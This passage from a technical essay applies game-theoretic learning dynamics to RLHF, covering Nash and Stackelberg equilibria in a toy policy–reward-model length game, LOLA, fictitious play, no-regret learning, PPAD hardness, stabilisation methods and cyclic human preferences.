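Aumann and Brandenburger also treat a player's mixed strategy as the other players' uncertainty about what that player will do. With two players, these beliefs form a Nash equilibrium if both players know the payoffs, each other's rationality and each other's beliefs. With three or more, the beliefs must be common knowledge (everyone knows them, knows that everyone knows them, and so on), and any differences between the players' beliefs must come from differences in their information.

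### A policy, a reward model and response length

A small invented example shows what the argument leaves open. A policy chooses only the length $t$ of its responses, from 0 to 1. A response of length $t$ is worth $t(1-t)$ to the reader, so the ideal length is 1/2. The developers don't know this formula. They have a reward model that scores length linearly, as $st$, and they keep refitting the slope $s$ to the policy's current outputs. The score matches the true value when $st = t(1-t)$, which gives $s = 1-t$. (At $t = 0$ every slope fits, so take the limit, $s = 1$.)

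The policy maximises $st - t^2/2$, where $t^2/2$ stands in for the KL penalty with a reference policy at length 0. For a given $s$, the slope of this payoff is $s - t$, so the policy's best response is $t = s$. The reward model minimises its error $(s - (1-t))^2/2$, so its best response is $s = 1 - t$. Both conditions hold only at $t = s = 1/2$, the game's one Nash equilibrium, where the policy's payoff is $1/4 - 1/8 = 1/8$. Each payoff is concave in the player's own choice, so zero slope for both players guarantees a full equilibrium here.

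Suppose the two sides alternate exact best responses, starting from $t = 0$. The refit gives $s = 1$, and the policy moves to $t = 1$. The next refit gives $s = 0$, the policy returns to $t = 0$, and the cycle repeats forever. Other starting points also produce cycles. For example, from $t = 0.3$, the length alternates between 0.3 and 0.7.

Small simultaneous gradient steps behave differently. With step size $\eta$, the updates are

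$$t \leftarrow t + \eta\,(s - t), \qquad s \leftarrow s + \eta\,(1 - t - s)$$

Each step rotates the pair $(t, s)$ around the equilibrium and multiplies its distance from the equilibrium by $\sqrt{1 - 2\eta + 2\eta^2}$. With $\eta = 0.1$ the factor is about 0.91, so the pair spirals in. Starting from $t = 0$ and $s = 1$, the length overshoots to about 0.62 on the 15th step, and after 50 steps the pair is within 0.005 of the equilibrium. With $\eta = 1$ each step is a full best response, the factor is 1, and the pair circles without getting closer.

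### Anticipating the refit

A policy could do better by taking the refit into account. The refit sets $s$ to $1 - t$, so the policy's payoff after the refit is $t(1-t) - t^2/2$. Its slope is $1 - 3t$, so the best length is 1/3. The refit then gives $s = 2/3$, and the policy gets $2/9 - 1/18 = 1/6$ instead of 1/8.

This outcome is a Stackelberg equilibrium, the solution of a game in which a leader commits first, anticipating the follower's best response. If $\mathrm{BR}_2(x)$ is the follower's best response to $x$, the leader's and follower's strategies are

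$$x^* \in \arg\max_x\; u_1\big(x, \mathrm{BR}_2(x)\big), \qquad y^* = \mathrm{BR}_2(x^*)$$

If the follower has several best responses, the usual convention picks the one that is best for the leader.

The policy is not best responding at a length of 1/3, because moving to $t = 2/3$ while $s$ is still 2/3 would raise its payoff from 1/6 to 2/9. But the next refit would then cut $s$ to 1/3 and the payoff to 0. The policy therefore keeps its advantage only if it is committed to a length of 1/3, meaning that it stays there even when moving would raise its payoff until the next refit.

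A leader in this game can't do worse than at the Nash equilibrium, since it can always commit to its Nash strategy. Garrido-Merchán gives an example in which a leader benefits from commitment even though one of its two actions gives it a higher payoff whatever the follower does. Without commitment, the leader plays that action and gets 2. If it commits to a coin toss between the two actions, it gets 3.5, because the toss makes the follower willing to switch to the action the leader prefers.

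If the players in a two-player zero-sum game can randomise, the Stackelberg and Nash payoffs are equal by the minimax theorem. They can differ when the payoffs don't add up to a constant, as in the length example.

### Stopping, getting there and doing well

People who call a Nash equilibrium the outcome of learning may mean that learning can stop there, that it will get there, or that the result is good. In the length example, best-responding learners can stop only at $t = 1/2$. Whether they get there depends on the update rule, which is the subject of a large literature on convergence. Whether the result is good depends on whose payoff you look at:

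| | Length $t$ | Slope $s$ | Policy's payoff | Value to the reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Stackelberg equilibrium, policy leading | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 2/9 |

The Nash equilibrium is worse for the policy but ideal for the reader, though only because of the penalty's particular weight. If the penalty is $\beta t^2/2$, the Nash length is $1/(1+\beta)$ and the Stackelberg length is $1/(2+\beta)$. With $\beta = 0.25$, the Nash length of 0.8 is worth only 0.16 to the reader, while the Stackelberg length of about 0.44 is worth almost 0.25. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the Nash length approaches 1, where the response is worthless to the reader.

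The equilibrium length is longer than is best for the policy because the reward model has the wrong functional form. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, study learners whose models of the world can't be right whatever data they see. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is optimal given its beliefs, and its beliefs fit the data generated by the players' strategies as closely as its model allows. They prove that if such learners' behaviour converges, it converges to one of these equilibria.

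One of their examples closely matches the length game. A worker faces a progressive tax but believes that everyone pays a flat rate, so the worker mistakes the average tax rate for the rate on the next unit of income. The average rate is lower, so the worker works too much. The reward model's slope $1-t$ is likewise the average value per unit of length, while the marginal value is only $1-2t$.

An equilibrium can be better for a player and also harder to learn. In a second version of the tax example, the worker fits a line that need not pass through zero, learns the correct rate on extra income and works the right amount. The same fix works for the reward model. If the policy's lengths vary evenly around $t$ and the fitted line can have an intercept, the slope becomes $1-2t$ and the Nash equilibrium moves to $t = 1/3$, the length that the anticipating policy chose. But alternating best responses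 now double the distance between $t$ and $1/3$ each round, until $t$ is again jumping between 0 and 1.

Research on performative prediction, which studies predictive models that change the behaviour they predict, makes the same distinction. A stable model is the best one for the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged. *Performative Prediction* (2020) gives conditions under which repeated retraining converges to such a model. An optimal model has the lowest error of any model, measured after people have responded to it. *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes this as a Stackelberg equilibrium. An optimal model never has higher error than a stable one by this measure, but it is not always stable.

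Retraining tends to find the stable model because data collected under the current model generally don't show how a different one would perform after deployment. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that iterative methods usually find a stable point quickly if people's behaviour changes smoothly enough with the model. These methods are guaranteed to find the optimum only if the error after deployment is convex in the model's parameters, which is a much stronger assumption.

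### Learners that model the other's learning

The assumption that each learner treats the other as fixed is a choice made by whoever designs the training. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, drop it. Their method, LOLA, has a learner evaluate its strategy against the opponent as it will be after one more training step. If $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ are the learners' parameters and $V^1$ and $V^2$ their expected returns, learner 1 maximises

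$$V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2 + \Delta\theta^2), \qquad \Delta\theta^2 = \eta\, \nabla_{\theta^2} V^2(\theta^1, \theta^2)$$

The step $\Delta\theta^2$ depends on $\theta^1$, so learner 1's gradient has an extra term that measures how learner 1's strategy changes what the opponent learns next.

In the length example, anticipating the refit moves the resting point away from the Nash equilibrium. A policy that anticipates a refitting step of size $\alpha$ settles at a length of $t = 1/(2+\alpha)$, which is 1/2 if it anticipates nothing and 1/3 if it anticipates a full refit. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the policy settles at about 0.476 and gets 0.136, slightly more than the 0.125 it gets at the Nash equilibrium.

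Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each learner could base its choice on the previous round. Mutual cooperation gave each learner a reward of −1 per round, and mutual defection gave −2. Over 50 training runs, pairs of ordinary "naive" gradient learners averaged −1.98, so they almost always defected. Pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06 and mostly learned tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move.

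Tit-for-tat and constant defection are both Nash equilibria of the repeated game, so LOLA succeeded here by reaching a better equilibrium. In the length example, by contrast, anticipation leads away from the only equilibrium. LOLA can also help learners reach an equilibrium at all. In repeated matching pennies, LOLA learners reached the only equilibrium in 98.8% of cases, while naive learners with exact gradients never did.

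A learner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma also gained by switching to LOLA, whether the other learner was naive or used LOLA. Two naive learners got −1.99 each. When one switched to LOLA, it got −1.28 and the other got −1.54. When both used LOLA, they got −1.04 each. A more elaborate learner that expected its opponent to use LOLA got −1.17 against a LOLA learner, which was no better than using LOLA itself.

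LOLA assumes that the other learner is naive, which is false when both learners use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) describes this as "arrogant" behaviour, since each learner tries to shape the other without adapting to being shaped itself. It also notes that a LOLA update can be non-zero at a stable point where naive learners would stop. The argument from mutual best response therefore doesn't apply to such learners.

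### Commitment and the speed of updates

Nash defined his equilibrium for non-cooperative games, which Harsanyi describes as games in which players can't commit themselves to a strategy. A program in training doesn't commit itself either, but changing slowly can have a similar effect. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, show this for a decision-maker that deploys a model and people who adapt to it. If one side updates much more often, it has time to settle on a best response before the other moves again, which puts the slower side in the position of a leader.

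If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers adapt to it and the filter's owner leads. If the owner retrains it every few hours while spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers lead, because they care how their emails fare against the retrained filter. Ride-sharing drivers have exploited a fast-updating pricing algorithm in this way by logging off together, waiting for the fare to rise and logging back on.

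Leading isn't always better than following. Zrnic and colleagues prove that when the decision-maker uses logistic regression, a standard classification method, and people want the highest score they can get, both sides prefer the outcome when the people lead.

Moving slowly is not enough to make a learner act as a leader, though. Suppose the developers in the length example fully refit the reward model after every small policy update, so that $s$ always equals $1-t$. A policy that still treats $s$ as fixed follows the slope $s - t = 1 - 2t$ and stops at the Nash length of 1/2. To find the leader's length of 1/3, it would have to compare the payoffs from different lengths, each measured after the reward model has been refit.

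## Whether learning reaches the equilibrium

Best-responding learners can stop only at a Nash equilibrium, but they may never stop. Whether learners converge depends on both the learning rule and the game. In the length example, exact best responses cycled forever, while small gradient steps converged. Several simple rules reach an equilibrium, at least on average, in every finite two-player constant-sum game. Nobody has found a practical rule that does so in every general-sum game, and a few theorems partly explain why.

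### Fictitious play

George Brown proposed fictitious play in 1951. In each round, each player counts how often the opponent has used each action and plays a best response to those frequencies. In matching pennies, Row shows heads as long as Column's past choices contain more heads than tails, then switches. The runs of heads and tails get longer, but slowly enough that each player's overall share of heads approaches one half. Julia Robinson proved the same year that the frequencies converge to equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game.

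Convergence can be very slow. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the error after $t$ rounds shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$, but Daskalakis and Pan disproved this. With $n$ actions per player, some ways of breaking ties can make the error shrink only as $t^{-1/n}$. With ten actions, reducing the error tenfold could then take ten billion times as many rounds.

In general-sum games fictitious play may not converge at all, as Shapley showed in *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (1964). In his example, Row wants to match Column's number, while Column wants to be one number below Row, with 3 counting as one below 1:

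| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 | Column plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row plays 2 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Row plays 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

In the only equilibrium, both players choose each number a third of the time and get 1/3 each. Suppose instead that both start with 1. Row has no reason to move, but Column does better with 3 and switches. Row eventually follows. Column then moves to 2 and Row follows, then Column moves to 1 and Row follows, and the cycle restarts.

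A player switches only when new choices outweigh the whole history, so the runs get longer. In the limit, each run is about 1.47 times as long as the one before it, and a full cycle of six runs takes about ten times as long as the previous cycle. Recent play therefore always makes up a large part of the record, and the share of each number keeps swinging between about 13% and 59%.

The players do better by cycling than they would at equilibrium. The cycle never includes the three cells where both get 0, so one of them wins every round. In the long run, each player's average payoff stays between about 0.41 and 0.59, compared with 1/3 at equilibrium.

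Shapley's proof depends on where the players start, but not on exact payoffs or on how they break ties. Ganzfried (2022), in *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample*, found that random mixed starting strategies led to equilibrium about a third of the time in a representative game of this kind. Foster and Young, in *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, give examples where fictitious play fails to converge even in games where the players need to coordinate. In such games, learners that gradually forget the past and occasionally choose at random do coordinate in the long run.

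### Gradient steps that spiral outwards

Gradient learners react to the opponent's current strategy and not to its whole history. Take a zero-sum game in which Row picks a number $x$, Column picks $y$, and Column pays Row $xy$. This is matching pennies with the probabilities rescaled, since Row's payoff there is $(2p-1)(2q-1)$, except that $x$ and $y$ have no limits. The equilibrium is $x = y = 0$. If both players take a gradient step of size $\eta$ at the same time, the updates are

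$$x \leftarrow x + \eta y, \qquad y \leftarrow y - \eta x$$

The new squared distance from the equilibrium is $(x + \eta y)^2 + (y - \eta x)^2 = (1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2)$. The cross terms cancel, so the distance grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$ at every step, wherever the players are. With $\eta = 0.1$, the factor is $\sqrt{1.01}$, about 1.005, so 100 steps multiply the distance by about 1.64.

Each step is at right angles to the line from the equilibrium to the current point. Infinitely small steps would follow a circle, but a step of any finite size ends slightly outside it. Smaller steps only slow the drift outward. With $\eta = 0.1$, one trip around the equilibrium takes about 63 steps and increases the distance from it by 37%. With $\eta = 0.01$, it takes about 630 steps and adds 3%. If the players take turns, each reacting to the other's latest move, they stay on a closed loop around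 the equilibrium, with no long-run drift toward or away from it.

The length example converged under the same kind of update because each side's payoff curved downwards in its own choice, which pulled that choice back towards the equilibrium. The payoff $xy$ is linear in each player's own choice, so there is no such pull. Expected payoffs in any finite game are also linear in each player's own probabilities.

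### No-regret learning

A learner's regret is the amount by which the best single action in hindsight would have beaten what the learner actually earned. A no-regret algorithm is a learning rule whose average regret per round approaches zero, whatever the opponent does. One example is multiplicative weights, which keeps a weight for each action, multiplies it by $e^{\eta \times \text{payoff}}$ after every round, and plays actions in proportion to their weights. With a well-chosen $\eta$, its average regret over $T$ rounds is at most proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$. (Fictitious play is not a no-regret algorithm, because an opponent that anticipates it can win every round of matching pennies.)

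If both players in a finite zero-sum game use no-regret algorithms, their average strategies approach an equilibrium. The proof takes only a few lines. Let $x_t$ and $y_t$ be the strategies in round $t$, let $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ be their averages over $T$ rounds, and suppose that each player's average regret is at most $\varepsilon$. Payoffs are linear in each player's probabilities, so playing $x$ in every round would have earned Row $u(x, \bar{y})$ on average. The two regret bounds are therefore

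$$\max_x u(x,\bar{y}) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_t u(x_t,y_t) \le \varepsilon, \qquad \frac{1}{T}\sum_t u(x_t,y_t) - \min_y u(\bar{x},y) \le \varepsilon$$

Adding them cancels the payoffs that the players actually received:

$$\max_x u(x,\bar{y}) - \min_y u(\bar{x},y) \le 2\varepsilon$$

The left side is the exploitability of $(\bar{x},\bar{y})$, so it approaches zero along with the regret. With multiplicative weights, cutting this bound to a tenth takes 100 times as many rounds.

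The cancellation works only because one player's gain is the other's loss. In a general-sum game, the two sums contain different payoffs and don't cancel. The regret bounds still say something about the record of which actions the players used together. If $\mu$ is the distribution of action pairs in that record, then in the limit, for Row and every fixed action $a'$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{(a,b)\sim\mu}\,[u_1(a,b)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{(a,b)\sim\mu}\,[u_1(a',b)]$$

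and the same holds for Column. A distribution with this property is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Players who were about to receive actions drawn from $\mu$ would gain nothing on average by deciding beforehand to ignore them and always play one action. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the two players' draws are independent.

The difference can be large. In the following game, C is a worse action than A or B whatever the other player does, so no Nash equilibrium uses it:

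| | Column plays A | Column plays B | Column plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |
| Row plays B | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 1, −1 |
| Row plays C | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the players cycle through A, B and C together, playing (A, A), (B, B) and (C, C) a third of the time each. Each player averages 4/3. A player who always chose A would get 2, 0 and 1 in those three cases, for an average of 1, and always choosing B is no better. Neither player has any regret, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium, even though both spend a third of their time on an action that is never sensible.

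A correlated equilibrium must pass a stricter test, in which no player can raise its average payoff by changing its action, even if the change depends on which action it was dealt. The example fails this test because a player that replaced C with A and kept its other actions unchanged would raise its average to 5/3. Some learning rules pass the test by also minimising regret about such replacements, but they still need not lead to a Nash equilibrium. In Shapley's game, for example, drawing one of the six cells of the cycle at random is a correlated equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, and it gives each player an average payoff of 1/2.

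Even in zero-sum games, convergence is guaranteed only for average play. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) lists cases in which the averages converge while the current strategies cycle, diverge or behave chaotically.

### Learners that see only their own payoffs

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, show that a very broad class of learning rules, not just the ones discussed so far, fails for a common reason. They call a learning process uncoupled if each player adjusts its strategy without using the other players' payoffs, though it may use its own payoffs and everyone's current strategies. Fictitious play and gradient play are uncoupled, as is any training in which each network receives only its own loss. LOLA is not, because it differentiates the opponent's expected return.

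One of their two proofs uses a game with three players, each with two actions. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. At the only equilibrium, everyone plays each action half the time. If player 3's payoffs change slightly, player 1's equilibrium probability has to move from 1/2 to some nearby number $z$ to keep player 3 indifferent, while the others stay at 1/2. A process that always converges must leave player 1 still at this new equilibrium. But player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule must also leave player 1 still at $(z, 1/2, 1/2)$ in the original game, even though that point is not an equilibrium there.

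Player 1 therefore does not correct small errors of its own when the others are at 1/2, and the same argument applies to the other two players. This means that the matrix describing how the players move near the equilibrium has only zeros on its diagonal. Its eigenvalues then add up to zero, but they would all need negative real parts for the equilibrium to be stable in the sense the theorem requires.

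The theorem assumes that learning is smooth and deterministic and depends only on current strategies. It does not rule out convergence in special families of games, such as two-player zero-sum games, where a player who knows their own payoffs also knows the opponent's. It also allows uncoupled rules that converge to correlated equilibria, and rules that stay near a Nash equilibrium most of the time but keep leaving it. In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2006), Hart and Mas-Colell show that uncoupled players who experiment at random and remember the last two periods can reach a pure-strategy equilibrium in any game that has one.

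Hart and Mas-Colell point out that an uncoupled learner has all the information that Aumann and Brandenburger's rational players need to be at an equilibrium, but that this information isn't enough for learning to reach one.

### A game with the wrong shape

Milionis and colleagues dropped the restriction to uncoupled rules. Their theorem covers any deterministic, memoryless rule that moves strategies continuously, even if it uses every player's payoffs. They prove that no such rule can have the equilibria as its only long-run behaviour in a variant of rock-paper-scissors where the equilibria form a closed loop of six line segments. Some starting points must lead somewhere else, or the process must cycle or drift away from an equilibrium.

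The obstacle is that the loop has a hole, while the set of all mixed strategies does not. Similarly, no continuous motion can carry a whole disc onto its rim.

A loop of equilibria is a rare coincidence, and a tiny change to the payoffs usually breaks it up. For games without such coincidences, Milionis and colleagues describe rules that do converge. But they also extend the impossibility result to approximate equilibria, and randomly chosen payoffs have a positive probability of producing a game where this extension holds. With payoffs between 0 and 1, it covers approximate equilibria in which players could still gain up to about 0.09 by switching strategies. Neither theorem covers random rules or rules with memory.

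Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, add that the theorem about exact equilibria uses a demanding definition of convergence. If the players only have to end at some equilibrium from every starting point, the trivial rule of picking an equilibrium and moving straight towards it works in every game, but it requires finding the equilibrium first.

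### The cost of computing an equilibrium

Finding an equilibrium is hard in a sense made precise by PPAD, the class of problems that reduce to one called End-of-a-Line. In that problem, each point in a network has at most one arrow in and one arrow out. Given a point where a line of arrows starts, the task is to find another point where a line ends. Such a point must exist, and short programs give the neighbours of any point, but the network may have $2^n$ points, and following the line could take almost that many steps.

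Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in PPAD. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved this for approximate equilibria with exponentially small error, and Chen, Deng and Teng extended the hardness to polynomially small error, as *Pure-Circuit* (2022) recounts. The problem is hard even with two players, and Batziou, Fearnley and colleagues (2026) show in *The Complexity of Sparse Win-Lose Bimatrix Games* that it stays hard when every payoff is a win or a loss and the table contains very few wins.

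These results assume that PPAD contains problems with no polynomial-time solution, which most researchers believe but nobody has proved. They concern the worst case, so typical games could still be easy to solve. They also don't apply to finite two-player zero-sum games, which linear programming solves quickly. That exception relies on players being able to choose any probabilities for their actions. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, prove that even finding an approximate stationary point is PPAD-hard when one player minimises and the other maximises a quadratic polynomial. A zero-sum game between neural networks can therefore be hard to solve too.

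Unless PPAD is easy, PPAD-completeness rules out any learning rule that is quick to compute and always reaches equilibrium in a reasonable number of steps. It does not rule out a rule that has quick steps but takes exponentially many of them to reach equilibrium. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that such a rule is also impossible, again unless PPAD is easy. They prove this for two families of rules, including rules that move straight to a chosen equilibrium, but also show that the usual style of proof is unlikely to settle the general case.

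The problem is easier when a larger error is allowed. In a two-player game with $n$ actions each, there is always an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium in which each player chooses uniformly at random from a list of about $\log n/\varepsilon^2$ actions, which may include repeats. Trying every such list takes time $n^{O(\log n/\varepsilon^2)}$, according to *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007). This is slower than polynomial time but far faster than exponential time.

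Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, proved that for a small enough constant error, hardly any improvement is possible. His proof assumes a PPAD version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). ETH itself concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for $n$ variables that satisfy a list of conditions on three variables each. It said that 3-SAT takes time $2^{cn}$ for some $c > 0$. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm that takes time

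$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

apart from a polynomial factor, as Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes it as well.

The effect on equilibrium computation is small:

- PPAD-completeness never relied on ETH, so it stands.
- Rubinstein's bound keeps its support. An End-of-a-Line problem of size $n$ can be rewritten as a 3-SAT problem with roughly $n$ variables, so the new algorithm speeds it up too. But his hypothesis ignores logarithmic factors in the exponent, and a logarithmic factor is all that the algorithm gains. A stricter hypothesis, with an exponent of exactly $cn$, would now be false.
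- *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) states a similar bound that would lose its support only if End-of-a-Line took time $2^{O(n^{1-\delta})}$ for some $\delta > 0$. The new algorithm is much slower than that.
- One bound did assume ETH for 3-SAT. It said that no polynomial-time algorithm finds an approximate equilibrium with a high total payoff. The stated assumption is false, but the proof shows that such an algorithm would solve 3-SAT in time of about $2^{\sqrt{n}}$, which is still far out of reach.

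In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch suggests replacing ETH with the assumption that, for some $c < 1$, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time $2^{n^c}$. This would restore the bound on high-payoff equilibria if $c$ is above one half. The refutation has no practical effect on solving games. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026), Szeider calculates that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, more than any computer could store.

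### How to stop the cycling in constant-sum games

In two-player constant-sum games, three techniques deal with cycling, and the payoff $xy$ is simple enough to show how each one works.

Averaging each player's strategy over time cancels out the cycle, although the players themselves keep cycling. Each step changes $x$ by $\eta y$, so the average of $y$ over $K$ steps is the total change in $x$ divided by $\eta K$. If the players take turns, $x$ stays bounded, so the average of $y$ shrinks in proportion to $1/K$, as does the average of $x$. Averaging also works with simultaneous steps if the strategies are bounded and the steps shrink at a suitable rate, because gradient play is then a no-regret algorithm. Swamy and colleagues apply the no-regret argument to a single policy that plays both roles.

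The drawback is that the current strategy keeps cycling, and only the average approaches the equilibrium. A table of probabilities is easy to average, but averaging the weights of several neural networks does not average their behaviour. A developer would have to keep the old networks and pick one at random for each response, or train a new network to imitate the mixture. Last-iterate convergence, in which the current strategy itself approaches the equilibrium, would be more convenient.

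The extragradient method achieves this by looking one step ahead. Each player takes a trial step, measures the slope at the point where the two trial steps lead, then returns to the starting point and takes the real step with that slope. In the $xy$ game, the trial point is $(x+\eta y,\, y-\eta x)$, so the real updates are

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta(y - \eta x), \qquad y \leftarrow y - \eta(x + \eta y)$$

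The extra terms, $-\eta^2 x$ and $-\eta^2 y$, point directly toward the equilibrium. They outweigh the outward drift, so each step multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by $\sqrt{1-\eta^2+\eta^4}$. With $\eta = 0.1$, 100 steps reduce the distance to about 0.61 times its starting value, whereas ordinary steps would increase it to about 1.64 times that value.

Optimistic methods get nearly the same effect without a trial step. They assume that the slope will change over the next step as it did over the last, so they use twice the current slope minus the previous one:

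$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,(2y_t - y_{t-1}), \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t - \eta\,(2x_t - x_{t-1})$$

The distance after 100 steps is again about 0.61 of the original. An optimistic step needs one slope calculation per player, while an extragradient step needs two, which matters when the slope comes from a large network. Milionis and colleagues cite proofs that both approaches converge in zero-sum games, but the proofs don't extend to general-sum games.

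Regularisation changes the game instead of the learning rule. Suppose each player's payoff includes a penalty for moving away from a reference point, $\tau x^2/2$ for Row and $\tau y^2/2$ for Column. Each payoff then curves downwards in the player's own choice, as in the length example, and each step multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by $\sqrt{(1-\eta\tau)^2 + \eta^2}$. The players converge only if the penalty is strong enough for the step size. With $\eta = 0.1$, they still spiral outwards if $\tau = 0.01$, and they converge once $\tau$ is slightly above 0.05. If $\tau = \eta$, the updates are identical to those of the extragradient method.

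In that example, the penalty left the equilibrium in place only because the reference point was already there. If the reference point is instead $x = 1$, $y = 0$ and $\tau = 1$, the players converge to $x = 1/2$, $y = -1/2$. With $\tau = 0.1$ they end much closer to the true equilibrium, at about $x = 0.01$, $y = -0.10$, but need smaller steps to get near it quickly. A developer can avoid this trade-off by solving the penalised game, moving the reference point to the solution, and repeating. With $\tau = 1$, each round cuts the distance from the true equilibrium by about 29%. The KL penalty in RLHF can stabilise a game between language models in the same way, and Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, depends on it.

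A penalty can make learning converge even in a general-sum game, if it curves each player's payoff strongly enough to outweigh the effect of the players' choices on the slopes of the original payoffs. The game then has a single equilibrium, and small gradient steps converge to it from any starting point. But the penalty may have to be so strong that the equilibrium lies close to the reference point, in which case the players learn little.

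## Human preferences as a two-player game

People's comparisons of responses define a two-player constant-sum game, so the convergence guarantees for such games apply. Its equilibrium is a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time, and it exists even when people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Whether developers should aim for this policy is less clear, because a majority may prefer responses that don't serve people well.

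### Building the game

For a given prompt, let $P(y \succ y')$ be the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers response $y$ to response $y'$. A preference model estimates this probability. The person must choose one of the two, so $P(y \succ y') + P(y' \succ y) = 1$, and therefore $P(y \succ y) = 1/2$.

If the players choose policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$, the first player's payoff is its probability of winning the comparison:

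$$P(\pi \succ \pi') = \sum_{y,\,y'} \pi(y)\,\pi'(y')\,P(y \succ y')$$

The second player's payoff is $P(\pi' \succ \pi)$, which makes the game constant-sum. It is also symmetric, since both players choose from the same policies and swapping their policies swaps their payoffs. With many prompts, each payoff is an average over prompts. If a policy can answer every prompt independently, the game splits into a separate game for each prompt.

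The value of this game is 1/2. Neither player can guarantee itself more than that, because the other could copy its policy and win half the time. By the minimax theorem, the amounts that the two players can guarantee add up to 1, so each must be exactly 1/2. An equilibrium policy $\pi^*$ therefore satisfies

$$P(\pi^* \succ \pi) \ge \tfrac{1}{2} \quad \text{for every policy } \pi$$

This includes any policy that someone trains specifically to beat $\pi^*$.

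Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* that several preference models in use, including the one in Munos and colleagues, do not guarantee that the two probabilities add up to 1. For example, a judge that favours whichever response it sees first would break this rule. A simple fix is to query the model in both orders and average the two answers.

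### Why a reward model cannot represent a cycle

Suppose a third of people rank three responses in the order $y_1, y_2, y_3$, a third in the order $y_2, y_3, y_1$, and a third in the order $y_3, y_1, y_2$. Each person's ranking is consistent, yet two thirds prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, two thirds prefer $y_2$ to $y_3$, and two thirds prefer $y_3$ to $y_1$. This is the Condorcet paradox. No set of rewards can match all three majorities, with or without the Bradley-Terry formula, because that would require $r(y_1) > r(y_2) > r(y_3) > r(y_1)$.

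Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if no pair of responses is tied, rewards can order every pair as the majority does exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle. Without a cycle, these preferences rank all the responses, so any rewards that decrease from the top of the ranking to the bottom will match them.

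Checking for cycles of three is enough. In a longer cycle, suppose A beats B and B beats C. If C beats A, these three form a cycle. If A beats C, leaving out B gives a cycle one step shorter. Repeating this eventually leaves a cycle of three.

A preference model can represent cycles because it scores pairs. One simple form, which Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, analyse, is

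$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(\phi(y)^\top \Theta\, \phi(y')\big)$$

where $\phi(y)$ is a list of numbers describing the response and $\Theta$ is a skew-symmetric matrix, so swapping the responses flips the sign of the score. Let $\phi$ place three responses at equal distances around a circle of radius 1, and let $\Theta$ have rows $(0, 1)$ and $(-1, 0)$. The score is then the sine of the angle from one response to the next, which is about 0.87, so each response beats the next one with a probability of about 70%.

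### An example with three groups

Munos and colleagues use an example with three groups of people to compare the equilibrium with what a reward model would choose. Each group cares about only one pair of responses and tosses a coin on the other two pairs:

| Group | Share of people | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1/3 - \epsilon$ | $y_2$ over $y_1$ |
| 2 | $1/3 + \epsilon/2$ | $y_1$ over $y_3$ |
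| 3 | $1/3 + \epsilon/2$ | $y_3$ over $y_2$ |

With $\epsilon = 0.06$, the shares are about 27.3%, 36.3% and 36.3%. Response $y_2$ beats $y_1$ with probability $0.273 + 0.727/2 = 0.637$. By the same calculation, $y_1$ beats $y_3$ and $y_3$ beats $y_2$, each with probability 0.682.

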